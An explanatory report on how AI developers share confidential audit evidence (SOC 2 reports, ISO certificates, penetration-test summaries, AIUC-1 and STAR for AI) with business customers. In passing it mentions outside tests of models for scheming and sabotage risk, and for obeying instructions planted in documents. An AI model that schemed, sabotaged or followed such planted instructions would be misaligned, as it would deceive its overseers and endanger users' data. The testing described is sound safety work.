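# Confidential sharing of third-party audit evidence with customers of AI developers

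## Why business customers ask for audit evidence, and the main terms

Companies that train AI models and sell access to them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, share audit evidence with their business customers. Audit evidence is the general name for documents in which an outside party reports what it examined at the company and what it found. Most of the public never sees these documents. Customers usually get them through a trust portal, the company's website for security and compliance documents, and often under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits how they may use and share the information. Most of this evidence concerns information security and how the company manages its processes, whereas public debate about AI is mostly about how the models behave.

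Suppose a hospital wants to summarise patient records with a model that runs on the developer's servers. The records have to leave the hospital, and nobody there can inspect the system that receives them. In *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI promises not to train its models on business customers' data by default and to encrypt that data in storage and in transit, and it lets qualifying organisations set how long it keeps the data. The hospital's security staff cannot confirm any of this by trying the product, since a chatbot answers the same way whether or not the company later deletes the conversation. They therefore ask for evidence from someone other than the developer.

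American health-privacy law does not require an AI developer to give customers evidence of its security practices. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital must sign a business associate agreement with any cloud provider that handles its records, in which the provider promises to safeguard them. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says the provider does not also have to give the hospital documentation of its security practices or let the hospital audit them. The provider is directly liable if it fails to protect the records, and a customer may require documents or audits by contract if its own risk analysis calls for them. HHS wrote this guidance for cloud providers in general, but it presumably applies to an AI developer that processes records on its own servers. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer the agreement, but a hospital that also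 wants evidence that they comply with it has to negotiate for that.

Three US bank regulators say in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* that a bank remains just as responsible for an activity when it hands that activity to a supplier. They expect more thorough checks for riskier activities. They say a bank may consider certifications and SOC reports (accountants' reports on a supplier's controls), and suggest asking whether a report's scope fits what the bank wants the supplier to do. When a supplier refuses to share what the bank asks for, they say the bank should write down what it could not find out, understand the resulting risk, and consider a remedy, such as closer monitoring or a different supplier.

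### The parties and what each wants

Four parties have a stake in a request for audit evidence: the developer, the auditor it hires, the customer (the organisation that buys or builds on the model), and people who are not customers but are affected by the model, such as patients and loan applicants. Accountants call the developer a "service organization" and the customer a "user entity", terms the Journal of Accountancy explains. If a hospital buys the model, the user entity is the hospital, not the person typing into the model.

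The developer wants to make the sale and to answer the security question only once. A single audit whose report serves every customer costs far less than an inspection by each of them. The developer also wants to withhold anything that would help an attacker or a competitor, such as the working details of its defences or the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Even the report on the developer's controls is treated as sensitive. Salesforce offers OpenAI's report on its compliance site, and under the terms on Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page, anyone who opens the material binds themselves and their employer to OpenAI's conditions.

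The auditor needs enough access to support a conclusion, and it has reasons to limit who reads its report. A company may share a SOC 2 report with customers, regulators, suppliers and directors, but wider use is restricted, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2017). Outside groups that test models have another reason for secrecy, because publishing a test can spoil it for the next model. The auditor's interest in its fee should also worry the other parties. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may drift into rubber-stamping.

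A business customer wants audit evidence for two reasons. Its security team wants to learn whether the records will be safe, including anything that went wrong during the audit period. The organisation also wants a document on file to show that it took reasonable care if something fails later. Brundage and colleagues rightly count this second use among the benefits of auditing, but a customer that mainly needs the document on file has little reason to read the exceptions deep in the report. Customers also don't have any particular stake in whether outsiders see the report.

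Patients and loan applicants want their files kept secret, and they want to know whether the system that handles those files leaks or makes mistakes. They have no contract with the developer and usually can't ask it for a report, so they depend on the hospital or bank to ask the right questions, on a regulator, or on what the developer chooses to publish. The hospital can represent the people affected reasonably well when it shares the harm, as with a leak of patient records, but its security team has no reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger plan a cyberattack on somebody else.

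### Five terms that are easy to confuse

An *attestation report* is an accountant's signed opinion on a company's claims about its controls, together with the tests behind the opinion. A control is a procedure or technical measure meant to prevent or detect a specified failure, such as a rule that removes a departing employee's access on the same day. The standard example of an attestation report is the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, which covers a service provider's controls for security and, if the provider chooses, for availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. The format comes from AICPA, the American accountants' body, whose *System and Organization Controls* describes the reports as a way to help readers assess and address the risks of outsourcing. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers all of these categories except processing integrity, for the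 period from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. Customers with an account can read it on OpenAI's *Trust Portal*.

*Conformity assessment*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines *certification* as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process or system meets specific requirements. ISO publishes many of the standards but does not certify anyone. Separate certification bodies do that, and ISO defines *accreditation* as the formal recognition of those bodies by an accreditation body. For example, Anthropic announced that it had received a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, from Schellman, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. The certificate covers Anthropic's management system and is not a test result for its model, Claude.

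Accountants and ISO standards use the word "attestation" differently. *What is certification?* (2021), from IAF, a now-closed international forum of accreditation bodies, quotes the standard ISO/IEC 17000, which classes certification as a kind of "third-party attestation". A supplier can therefore correctly call its ISO certificate an attestation, but an accountant would mean a different and much longer document. A customer who wants that document can avoid confusion by asking for the SOC 2 report by name.

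An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI gives two examples from o1, a model it released in 2024. Apollo, an outside research group, tested o1 for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. METR, another such group, set it tasks that measure how well a model works on its own and how well it does AI research. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more widely, for the study of whole organisations as well as models.)

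OpenAI then reported those findings in the o1 *system card*. A system card is a developer's own public report on a model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. It may include outside results, but the developer writes it and decides what goes in, so even a candid system card is not audit evidence in the strict sense.

In an *independent safety audit*, an outside party examines a developer's safety claims and practices, sees non-public information, and keeps control of its own conclusions. The audit can include an evaluation, but it also asks whether the developer does what it says it does, and whether that is good enough. The closest example from 2025 is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR looked at Anthropic's methods, evaluation results and descriptions of the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first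 audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, but they also wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR, so the classification is not disinterested. It seems fair to treat the review as a small early case, and full-scale auditing as still a proposal at that time.

Some items on a developer's compliance page fit none of these terms. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page shows SOC 2 and ISO badges beside a "Level One Self-Assessment" badge from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. A self-assessment may be accurate and useful, but it involves no examination by an outside party.

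### Protecting the data and controlling the model

The hospital has two concerns that call for different evidence. The first is whether the developer protects the records, including who can open them, how long they stay on its servers, and whether a thief could copy them. The second is whether the model behaves safely, for instance whether it puts the wrong dose into a discharge summary. A developer can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a developer with excellent access controls can still sell a model that invents test results.

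Outside scrutiny is much more developed for information security than for model safety. Brundage and colleagues describe conventional security auditing, with SOC 2 reports and certificates for ISO 27001 (the standard for managing information security), as mature and widely adopted. They estimate that probably only a few hundred full-time staff are dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier models, most of them in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. OpenAI's page reflects the difference. It says that an independent auditor has checked the controls on the systems that hold business data. Its description of model development mentions benchmarks, adversarial testing and monitoring but names no outside party, although OpenAI does work with outside testers and reports on some of their findings elsewhere.

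The two overlap in places. If an attacker can trick a model into revealing another person's data, that is both a security failure and a behavioural one. Theft of the weights is a security failure, but the worst consequences may come from what the thief does with the model once its safeguards are off. Brundage and colleagues count weight protection among the AI-specific risks for which outside assessment is still far less developed than ordinary security auditing, so a customer should not assume that a security report covers it.

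ISO/IEC 42001 is the most likely source of confusion because it is a standard about AI. It addresses how an organisation manages AI, which matters to model safety but is no substitute for evidence about a particular model. OpenAI states that its management system under the standard covers its consumer and business products and its models, and a hurried reader could mistake this for outside confirmation that the models are safe.

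### Who gets to read a finding

The same finding can go to four audiences. The public sees the least about security, but anyone can view OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate, for example. The public also gets system cards, which cover model behaviour. Customers under NDA can read the SOC 2 report and ask for more. In its *Security measures*, OpenAI promises summary details of its yearly penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, and of whether it has fixed the problems they found. Regulators can also read SOC 2 reports, and a law may entitle them to material that no customer sees. The developer's board has the strongest claim to the whole text, including the passages that embarrass management, because it is responsible for the company.

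Auditors write SOC 2 reports for readers that include customers, regulators and directors. For safety audits, however, Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, while "external stakeholders" get a summary or a redacted version (one with specified content removed before release). They do not treat customers under NDA as a separate group, so on a plain reading, a bank that reads a developer's full security report would get the same shortened safety report as a newspaper.

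Developers could fill that gap by giving customers more in confidence, about models as well as about data. This raises the question of whether evidence that customers read under NDA could replace a public system card or an independent safety audit. There is some case for both. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, and a large bank employs more experts than most members of the public can call on. But a system card also has readers who will never be customers, including patients and victims of cyberattacks, and a substitute would have to serve them too. To replace a safety audit, the evidence would have to cover the model and the developer's safety practices, and it would have to come from someone free to report unfavorable findings.

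## What the audit documents contain

The SOC 2 report is usually the most detailed audit document that a developer shows its customers. Like most of these documents, it covers security rather than the model's behaviour, although a few newer audit schemes also test how AI products behave.

### Inside a SOC 2 report

AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023), a sample report for accountants, has four parts: management's assertion, a description of the system, the auditor's report, and the auditor's tests with their results. *Demystifying the SOC 2 report*, a guide from the compliance company Strike Graph, also lists an optional fifth part, in which management responds to the problems the auditor found.

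Management's assertion is a letter in which the company's leaders claim that the description is accurate and that the controls are good enough to meet the company's commitments. According to Strike Graph's *SOC 2 report example*, the auditor drafts this letter and an executive signs it. The letter is therefore weak evidence that management has thought hard about its controls, but the signature makes management responsible for the claims.

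The company also supplies the system description. KPMG's *SOC reporting details* lists its contents as the infrastructure, software, procedures, people and data behind the service. The AICPA's description criteria (DC 200) specify what the company must disclose, including serious incidents that resulted from failed controls, but let the company choose the layout. A customer should probably read this part first, because it identifies the products the audit covers. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, its report covers the business versions of ChatGPT and the API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the models). The report therefore doesn't apply to a patient's notes that a nurse pastes into a personal ChatGPT account.

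The auditor's report contains the opinion. American accountants write the report under the AICPA's attestation standards. *Proposed Attestation Changes*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes how these standards are organized. AT-C 105 applies to every attestation engagement, and the sections numbered in the 200s give the rules for each level of service. A SOC 2 report results from an examination under AT-C 205. The handbook chapter *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* explains that the accountant must obtain "reasonable assurance" that the subject matter is free from material misstatement, and then express an opinion in writing. Reasonable assurance means a high level of confidence, but not certainty.

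Auditors assess the controls against a separate AICPA text, the Trust Services Criteria, which may change soon. The AICPA opened a consultation on revising it in October 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The Journal of Accountancy gives mid-January as the deadline for comments.

The tests fill a long table. Each row gives a control, the auditor's test of it, and the result. Suppose the control is that the developer removes departing employees' access on their last day. The auditor might pick 25 people from a list of everyone who left during the year and compare each person's last day with the date their account closed. If two accounts stayed open for another nine days, the auditor records an exception, a case where the control did not work as described.

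Only a Type 2 report contains tests of this kind. The accounting firm Moss Adams explains that in a Type 1 report the auditor assesses the description and the design of the controls, and in a Type 2 report the auditor also assesses whether they operated effectively. Type 1 applies to a single date and Type 2 to a period, often a year. From a Type 1 report, the hospital would learn that the developer had a sensible rule about departing employees, but not whether anyone followed it. A young company that doesn't yet have months of records to test can still use a Type 1 report, but a customer with sensitive data should ask when the Type 2 report will follow.

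Coverage varies from report to report. ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers only security, from August 2024 to July 2025. ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024), from a company that sells AI software for managing contracts, covers security, availability and confidentiality for the year to September 2024. Both companies and OpenAI leave out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Of the five categories, it is the closest to a test of whether a model's answers are right. An auditor would first need to define accurate processing for a system that can answer the same question in two different ways, which may be partly why AI companies avoid this category.

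### Exceptions, and controls that belong to somebody else

A SOC 2 report can contain exceptions and still have an unqualified opinion, meaning one without reservations. The auditor must judge whether the failures together mean that the company missed one of the criteria. Suppose the two late account closures did no harm, because logging in also required a company laptop and both people had returned theirs. The auditor could then give an unqualified opinion, and the exception would stay in the table. If the old accounts still opened customer records from any computer, the auditor might qualify the opinion, concluding that the controls met the criteria except in the removal of access. An adverse opinion means that the failures are so widespread that the company's claim as a whole is wrong. An auditor who can't get enough evidence to decide may decline to give an opinion.

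Management can't avoid a qualified opinion by admitting a problem in its assertion. CPA Academy notes that, under AT-C 205, a qualified or adverse opinion should still address the controls themselves.

Strike Graph notes that a SOC 2 audit is not technically a pass/fail process, although companies like to announce that they "passed" and people generally treat an unqualified opinion as success. A report with no exceptions and a report with six can have the same opinion, and the difference shows only in the table near the back. Management's responses can help explain the exceptions, for example by saying that the company has since automated the closing of accounts, but the auditor ordinarily doesn't examine those responses, so the customer has only the company's word for them.

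The report lists controls that the customer must carry out, because the developer's own controls won't work without them. Accountants call these "complementary user entity controls". The hospital would have to close the accounts of staff who leave and keep secret its API keys, the passwords that let its software use the model. If a nurse can still read patient summaries three months after leaving because the hospital never closed her account, the developer's controls may still have worked as described. A security team that files the report unread will miss this list, which is one of the few parts that require the customer to act.

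Other controls belong to suppliers. Developers often rent their servers, and OpenAI states that the infrastructure serving its products runs on cloud providers. A company's SOC 2 report can handle a supplier's controls in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the company's description includes the supplier's controls and the auditor tests them. Under the carve-out method, the company names the service the supplier provides and the controls it expects the supplier to have. The auditor doesn't test those controls but does examine how the company monitors the supplier.

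Carve-outs are normal because a large cloud provider can't admit the auditors of every company that rents its servers. But if the developer carves out its cloud provider, the hospital can't learn from the developer's report who can enter the building where its records are stored. It needs the cloud provider's own SOC 2 report for that.

An audit report can also leave out the AI developer. Many hospitals will buy a finished product from a software company that builds on another company's model. If the software company carves out the developer, its report may show no problems but not cover the servers where the model processes patient notes. A customer in this position should ask for reports from both the software company and the developer, and a third from the server provider if the developer rents its servers.

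### Restricted use and the shorter SOC 3 report

Auditors restrict SOC 2 reports to readers who know enough to understand them. RSM Canada's *Effective SOC reporting* includes prospective customers among these readers, so a hospital can read a developer's report before signing a contract. Moss Adams also includes accountants and other practitioners who work for customers.

The software company OneTrust (2025) states at the front of its SOC 2 report that the report is only for its management, its customers, and others with "sufficient knowledge and understanding" of the services covered. It calls anyone else a "non-specified user".

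This restriction is meant to prevent misunderstanding, whereas an NDA is meant to keep the report secret. A reader who doesn't know about carve-outs may think that the auditor checked the data centre, and one who has never seen a table of tests may mistake a single exception for a serious failure. The restriction also helps protect the auditor from strangers who claim that they relied on the opinion. Secrecy is the company's concern, and companies differ in how much of it they want. ANS marks its report "Commercial in Confidence" but has a copy on its own website, and ContractPod and OneTrust also have their reports on theirs.

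A company that wants a report it can publish can order a SOC 3 report. The auditor typically produces it from the SOC 2 examination, so it takes little extra work. According to PBMares' *SOC 3 Reports*, it contains the auditor's opinion and management's assertion but leaves out the detailed testing tables. A short outline of the system replaces the full description. Moss Adams says that demand is lower for SOC 3 reports than for SOC 2 reports.

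A SOC 3 report leaves out the tables, and therefore the exceptions listed in them. A qualified opinion would still appear, but if the auditor found six exceptions and judged that none of them undermined the opinion, a member of the public who reads the report will not learn of any. The patient is therefore less informed than the hospital even about security, where audit evidence is strongest. The report could give the number of exceptions and the areas they fell in without helping an attacker much, but the format doesn't require it.

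### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, on AI, apply to a management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs some part of its work. The auditor looks for evidence that the organisation has identified its risks and chosen controls for them, and that it keeps checking whether the controls work.

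Certification involves two audits. In Stage 1, the certification body mostly reads documents and decides whether the company is ready for Stage 2. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, Stage 2 takes three to nine days or more and combines document review with meetings with the people responsible for the system and its controls. The auditors look at monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and the correction of past mistakes. They report "nonconformities", where the company falls short of the standard, and opportunities for improvement. The certification body then decides whether to issue a certificate, which lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit every year.

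A developer's procedure might require an assessment of how each new AI product could harm people. For a medical summariser, the auditor can ask to see the assessment, and ask who approved it and what the company did about the risks it identified. If the assessment exists and the company followed its procedure, the auditor may well have nothing to report. Finding out how often the summariser gets doses right requires a different kind of test.

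The certificate is one or two pages long and lists the company's name, the standard, the scope, the dates and the certification body. The scope matters because a company can certify one division or product and leave out the rest.

A customer can learn more from the *statement of applicability*. Each standard has an annex of reference controls, 93 in the current ISO/IEC 27001 and 38 in ISO/IEC 42001. The developer records which controls it applies, whether it has put them in place, and why it has left any out. If it has excluded a control on the quality of training data, a customer can see that and ask about it. The developer writes this document and the auditor checks it, so it shows what the developer has committed to, but it contains no test results.

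Customers rarely see the audit report behind an ISO certificate. The report may name staff and describe weaknesses that the company has yet to fix. Certification bodies are also required to keep what they learn about a client confidential, so the report would have to come from the company. The company has little reason to offer it, since a certificate is meant to let other people rely on it without repeating the audit. A company can be certified while it still has minor nonconformities if it has an acceptable plan to correct them, and a customer who sees only the certificate can't tell how many there were, if any. In this respect, ISO certification gives the customer less information than SOC 2 does.

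When Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, it called the certificate "independent validation" of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. It listed rigorous testing and monitoring to verify that its systems behave as intended among the framework's key elements. Schellman, the certification body, examined whether Anthropic has a system for such testing and runs it in line with the standard. A reader could easily but wrongly infer that Schellman had tested Claude itself and found that it behaves as intended. The certificate contains no test score for any version of Claude, no limit on acceptable errors, and no judgment on whether Anthropic was right to release a particular model. Claude Opus 4 came out four months after the announcement. The certificate could cover the process that led to its release, but Schellman could not have seen the model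 when it decided to grant the certificate.

The rules for certifiers were also still developing. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems, was published later in 2025, and accreditation bodies have since begun to apply it. For example, India's accreditation board, NABCB, added the standard's requirements to the checklist in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). This timing suggests that certificates from the first years may be less uniform than later ones. It doesn't mean that Schellman did poor work, since an accreditation body had already approved it under the rules of the time.

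### Penetration tests and summary letters

A full penetration test report normally describes which systems the hired testers attacked, what they tried, and each weakness they found, with a severity rating, steps to reproduce it, and advice on fixing it. This detail is very useful to the developer's engineers, but it would be just as useful to an attacker, particularly before the weaknesses are fixed.

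Customers therefore tend to get a summary letter. A good one names the testing firm, gives the dates and the systems in scope, lists the number of weaknesses at each level of severity, and states whether the testers rechecked them after the fixes. OpenAI promises this kind of information, namely summary details and the status of its fixes. These letters aren't ordinarily subject to the AICPA's attestation standards, and their content varies a lot. Some do little more than confirm that a test took place. A customer should at least find out whether the tester or the developer wrote the letter, and whether the test included the product the customer is buying.

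When a customer receives only a letter about a security test, an auditor may have seen the full report. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to look for records of penetration tests and red teaming (simulated attacks) by independent specialists. An auditor who has read them can offer some reassurance that a real test took place, although the customer still can't see what the testers found.

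A conventional penetration test covers servers, networks and login systems. Testers can also attack the model itself, for example by hiding an instruction in a document to see whether the model follows it. A customer such as a hospital would want both kinds of test, and a letter describing the testing that mentions only "the application" may cover only the first.

### AIUC-1 and tests of behaviour

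AIUC-1 is the most developed attempt to put tests of AI behaviour into the familiar format of a certificate with an audit report. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI, launched it in 2025. It covers agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as looking up an account or issuing a refund. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* lists 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory and half dependent on what the agent does. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, so his account is friendly to the scheme.

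An accredited auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, and AIUC runs the technical tests, including thousands of hostile prompts, according to Sensiba (2026), one of the auditing firms. AIUC tries to make the agent invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools, or follow instructions planted by an attacker. The standard also requires outside testing for angry replies, high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception at least every three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. The certificate is valid for twelve months but lapses without the quarterly tests.

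If the medical summariser were an AIUC-1 certified agent, somebody outside the company would have tried to make it invent things. That test is much more relevant to the hospital's worry about wrong doses than anything in a SOC 2 report. But the tester might not have used discharge summaries, so the hospital would still need to test the summariser on its own kind of records.

A certified company receives a certificate, a badge for its website and a full audit report with the test results. Customers can easily find the badge, but they need the report, and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from an AI customer-service business, advises buyers to ask for it. They should check which product the certificate covers, which version of the standard applied (AIUC updates it every quarter) and how the agent scored. Companies publish the number of tests more readily than the scores. ElevenLabs reports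 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, reports more than 2,000. Neither announcement includes a pass rate, so the test counts are of little use to customers.

Most holders of AIUC-1 certificates build products on top of AI models. They include the audit software company Fieldguide (2026), the finance software company BlackLine and UiPath. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported BlackLine's certificate in November 2026. ElevenLabs is an exception because it trains its own voice models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists AIUC-1 among its public credentials. A hospital that buys a certified agent therefore gets test results for the agent as a whole, including the filters and restrictions the vendor has put around the model. The hospital learns little from them about how the same model would behave in another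 product.

Certificates can also build on each other. Limebear says companies that build agents on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, certified its voice agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time configuring the tests. Reusing the platform's assessment is efficient, and reasonable if the shared safeguards really are the same, but a mistake in that assessment could carry over into every certificate that relies on it.

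In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an independent assessment of the scheme, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which system to certify, and that the vendor also picks its auditor. Zeltser is more worried that AIUC itself writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. He compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies they rated.

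AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. This argument has some merit, since an ordinary auditor rarely pays for a customer's losses. But it only applies to harms that the policy covers and that lead to claims. If a certified agent helped a stranger to plan a cyberattack, the victim might never find out which agent it was, and AIUC would then pay nothing. Zeltser thinks the testing for such harms needs the closest look. They fall under the "society" heading, which covers cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. He warns that a vendor can sometimes satisfy controls under this heading, and under "safety", with documents alone. So AIUC probably has more incentive to test properly for losses to business customers than for the harms where the public has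 most at stake.

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they present as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 schemes. A customer could then get evidence about data protection and an agent's behaviour together. The AICPA's involvement partly answers Zeltser's complaint that AIUC-1 rests on AIUC's own authority. His complaint about AIUC's many roles stands unless the partners also divide up the testing, certifying and insuring.

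### CSA STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) runs STAR, a public registry where companies list their security credentials, and has added a programme for AI. STAR for AI is based on the AI Controls Matrix, a list of 243 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Coalfire's *AI Governance*. The programme mostly examines controls and paperwork, and does not run a standard set of tests on models.

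The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)'s *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the levels of STAR for AI. At Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire about its own controls and may have software check the answers. Level 2 requires an outside auditor. When the CSA launched Level 2 in November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the completed questionnaire and an automated score for its answers, according to the CSA's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. The CSA has since added a route for companies that hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not a 42001 one, and another that extends a SOC 2 report. Two companies with the same Level 2 badge may therefore have had quite different audits, and a customer has to look up which audit each company had. The CSA guards against false claims by requiring the auditor to submit the certificates for Level 2, according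 to its *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026).

Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Zendesk reached Level 2 of STAR for AI within weeks of the launch, and that Anthropic and the agent company Sierra had also submitted entries by May 2026. It also describes a planned annex on catastrophic risk, which would cover autonomous behaviour, uncontrolled escalation, loss of human oversight and failures across whole cloud systems. The existing controls don't fully address these risks, so until the annex is in use, a STAR for AI entry gives a customer little information about them.

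Since June 2026, companies in the registry have also been able to display an AIUC-1 mark (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). These entries are public but contain little information. Ada, for example, sells customer-service agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025) gives the version of the standard, a date in July 2025 and a general description of AIUC-1. It has no test results and doesn't identify which of Ada's agents AIUC tested.

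### The documents compared

| Document | Question it answers | Period covered | Usual audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | Did the company design suitable controls for security and any other chosen categories? | A single date | Customers and prospective customers, regulators |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Did those controls also work, and where did they fail? | A past period, often a year | Customers and prospective customers, regulators |
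| SOC 3 report | What did the auditor conclude overall? | The same period as the examination behind it | The public |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Does the company's management of information security meet the standard? | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | The public |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Does the company's management of AI meet the standard? | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | The public |
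| Statement of applicability | Which of the standard's reference controls does the company apply, and why not the others? | Current until the company revises it | Customers, often on request |
| ISO audit report | Where did the company fall short of the standard? | The audit visit and the records examined | The company and its certification body |
| Full penetration-test report | How could an attacker get in? | The days or weeks of the test | The company, sometimes its auditors |
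| Penetration-test summary letter | Did a test take place, and has the company fixed the serious weaknesses? | The same test, plus any retest | Customers |
| AIUC-1 audit report | How did a particular agent respond to attacks and difficult requests, and what safeguards surround it? | Twelve months, with tests at least every three months | The certified company, and customers who ask for it |
| STAR for AI entry | Which AI controls does the company claim, and has an outside auditor checked them? | Depends on the level and the certificate behind it | The public |

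## How developers give access under confidentiality terms

A hospital that wants a developer's SOC 2 report will usually start at the developer's trust portal, where nearly all the documents it can request concern information security.

### From the public page to the report

The hospital should first check whether the audits cover the product it wants to buy, which it can often do without an account. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) is a public table of ten products and the audit programmes that apply to each. ChatGPT for Healthcare falls under all three programmes for enterprise products: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001, and ISO/IEC 27701, a related standard on privacy. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents, fall under only two.

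The developer then checks who is requesting access. In *OpenAI Adds a Security Portal*, the lawyer Ralph Losey (2023) described trying to get into OpenAI's portal when it was new. To open the documents, he had to fill in a form and agree to four sets of terms and policies. One set, from SafeBase, a company he didn't recognise, was 6,009 words long, and he accepted it without reading it. The site immediately rejected his form because he had given a Gmail address. It accepted the form with his work address, but he then had to wait for approval. He also had to sign an NDA, which he said would expire in seven years.

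Losey trusted OpenAI less after this. His irritation is understandable, but the developer can use a work address to identify which organisation is accepting the terms. OpenAI now tells customers with active portal accounts where to find the latest report after signing in, so they may have an easier time than he did.

Microsoft explains its process in more detail. Its Service Trust Portal holds audit reports on its cloud services, including Azure, through which it sells OpenAI's models. To open the protected documents, someone at the hospital signs in with the organisation's account and accepts Microsoft's NDA for compliance materials. A free trial is enough, so the hospital can read the reports before it pays. Microsoft reserves some documents for people with particular roles, such as the organisation's compliance or security administrator.

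The hospital has to repeat part of this every year, because a SOC 2 report starts to go out of date as soon as the period it covers ends. Microsoft can email customers when it updates a document they have saved, and their download history shows whether a newer version exists. Google issues its main report every quarter, according to Google Cloud's *SOC 2*. Each report covers 12 months and comes out about two months after that period ends.

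Suppose the hospital uses Google's cloud and needs evidence up to 31 December. The newest report would end on 31 October, and a "bridge letter" would cover the remaining two months. In a bridge letter, the company's management summarises any material changes or problems since the last report. According to Microsoft's *SOC 2 Type 2 overview*, Microsoft's letters are the company's own statements and are not based on an auditor's examination. The hospital should file such a letter as a statement from the supplier, not as audit evidence.

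OpenAI's last two reports cover January to June 2025 and July 2025 to June 2026, with no gap between them. But a customer who asks for a report in November 2026 gets one that covers nothing after June, and should ask OpenAI what has changed since then.

Customers may not have a right to the full report. In its contractual security measures, OpenAI promises only "summary details" of its outside auditor's yearly reviews, on reasonable request. OpenAI currently gives customers more than this, but a hospital that needs to read every new report should ask for that right in its contract.

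### The terms on Salesforce's site

Some customers get a developer's report from another company. Salesforce, whose business software can use OpenAI's models, passes OpenAI's SOC 2 report on to its own customers under a page of conditions. Anyone who opens the report declares that they have the authority to bind their employer. A careful customer would read every clause literally, even though a court might not. An analyst who isn't sure they have that authority should ask their legal department before opening the report.

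The hospital may use the report only to evaluate OpenAI's services for itself or an affiliate, such as another company in the same group. That covers a decision to buy and presumably a later decision to renew. It doesn't cover research for a published comparison of AI developers or a consultancy's advice to its clients. The restriction is awkward for a software company that builds on OpenAI's models, because it will want to use the report to answer its own clients' security questions. The company can tell them what OpenAI already publishes, which is that it has a SOC 2 report and which period and categories the report covers. It can also say that it has read the report.

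The software company can probably also tell its clients that it was satisfied, since that is its own judgment. But if it was dissatisfied because, for example, the auditor found that OpenAI had been slow to close old accounts, it couldn't tell its clients why without disclosing the report's contents. The clients of OpenAI's customers are therefore more likely to hear reassurance than an explanation of what went wrong.

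Inside the hospital, only employees who need the report for the evaluation may see it, and they must have signed confidentiality agreements about as protective as OpenAI's terms. The security team and the in-house lawyer should qualify, but a strict reading of the clause would exclude a freelance security analyst or a board trustee who isn't an employee. The hospital must also protect the report at least as carefully as its own confidential papers of the same kind, so it shouldn't put a copy in a folder that all its staff can open.

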